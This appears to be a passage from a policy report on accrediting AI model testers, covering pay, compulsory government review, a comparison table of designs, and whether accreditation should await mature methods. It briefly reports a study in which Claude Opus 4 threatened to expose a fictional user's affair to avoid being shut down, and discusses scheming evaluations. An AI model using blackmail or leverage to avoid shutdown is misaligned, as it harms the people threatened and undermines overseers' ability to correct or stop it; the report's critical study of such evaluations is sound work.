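Pay would be an obstacle. In the nuclear example, a cybersecurity analyst earns about $122,000, roughly a quarter of METR's highest advertised salary. Two hundred employees would cost about $24 million a year at the lower salary and $101 million at the higher one. A national government can afford either, but it may struggle to justify paying a tester more than a minister. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that governments can sometimes relax their usual pay rules. But a government that did so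 would be recruiting from the same small group of people as METR and the developers, so it would add few testers unless it also trained newcomers.

Government testers also need the power to require developers to submit their models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised to give wide-ranging access to the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. A developer that can choose its testers can avoid public ones as well as private ones. Compulsory review would prevent this, at least in the country that introduced it. British observers feared that the US government would end up as the only reviewer of frontier AI.

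The US administration didn't publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that resulted from a presidential order of 2 June 2026. In September, organisations from the left and the right asked President Trump to release it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also objected to a confidential process. If officials test models by secret criteria, a developer with friends in government might get an easier review, and one that had annoyed the president might wait longer. Outsiders couldn't tell whether either outcome reflected an honest technical judgement. A public body can keep hazardous test questions secret and still publish its criteria, testing time and conclusions.

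Several governments working together might reduce the political risk and the duplication. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the EU that aims to improve the science of AI evaluation, wants internationally recognised methods. It also describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI, so even the government institutes aren't proposing to do all the testing themselves.

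### How the designs compare

The start times below are judgements based on the cases above and on earlier accreditation schemes.

| Design | Capacity added | Proof of competence | Independence from the developer | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers and endorsements | Potentially large, if academics and trainees join | Good with practical trials, weak with written exams | Little, if the developer still chooses and pays | A year or more for a trustworthy exam |
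| Generalist and specialist together | Moderate, by saving specialists' time | As good as the specialist's, if the right team makes the judgement | Mixed. Large firms have more clients but also consulting income | Now |
| Body that inspects auditors | None directly | Strong, because inspectors see real work | Strong, if developers don't control its money or board | About a year after a law passes |
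| AEF-1 and the letter | Little, unless testers jointly win more time | Weak | Some, mainly through disclosure | In use now |
| Government testing | Large, if governments train people | Depends on whom governments can hire | Strong towards developers, weak towards politicians | Institutes exist now, but expansion would probably take years |

Most of these designs can resist pressure from clients only if someone other than the client chooses the auditor. A speaker in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) suggested the rule "auditees can pay but not select", or a shared industry fund. He was most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting into weak standards and dependence on the companies' money, as he thought had happened in financial auditing. Such a rule would be easiest to adopt before large firms build a business around being chosen by clients.

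### Should accreditation wait for better methods?

All five designs assume that people can recognise good testing, but some researchers think the field can't do this yet. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming, which means an AI's attempts to pursue its own aims in secret. The institute found that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, and that people often exaggerated what the results meant. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute compared the studies to 1970s research that mistook chimpanzees' gestures for language.

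One well-known experiment showed that a model can resort to blackmail, but a customer can't learn from it how often the model would do so in an office. Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Most news coverage didn't mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options until it happened. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like, which is a reasonable purpose for a demonstration.

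An accreditation body that approved an unproven method today would give it undeserved authority. Accredited firms would then buy equipment and train staff for that method, which would give them reason to resist a better one that made their investment worthless. José Orallo of the University of Cambridge told Transformer that the science of evaluation is "non-existent". If he is right, an accreditor could check whether a firm keeps good records, but not whether its results are meaningful.

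Delaying accreditation until methods are settled wouldn't keep weak tests off the market. The White House accord has already created demand, and in most places a firm needs no permission to sell tests. If accreditors waited three years, buyers would meanwhile choose by brand and price, and the quickest and most lenient firms might do best. Those firms would then have the money and experience to influence the standards when they came.

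Some methods are also closer to maturity than others. In a hacking test, a program can confirm that the model broke into the computer, so an accreditor can at least check that reported successes are real. Someone testing for scheming has to infer what the model is trying to do, which is much harder to verify. The accreditor could therefore start by accrediting firms for a narrow range of hacking tests, require a practical trial and let the accreditation expire after a year. For scheming tests, it could for now only require firms to disclose their methods, control conditions and number of attempts, without declaring any firm competent.
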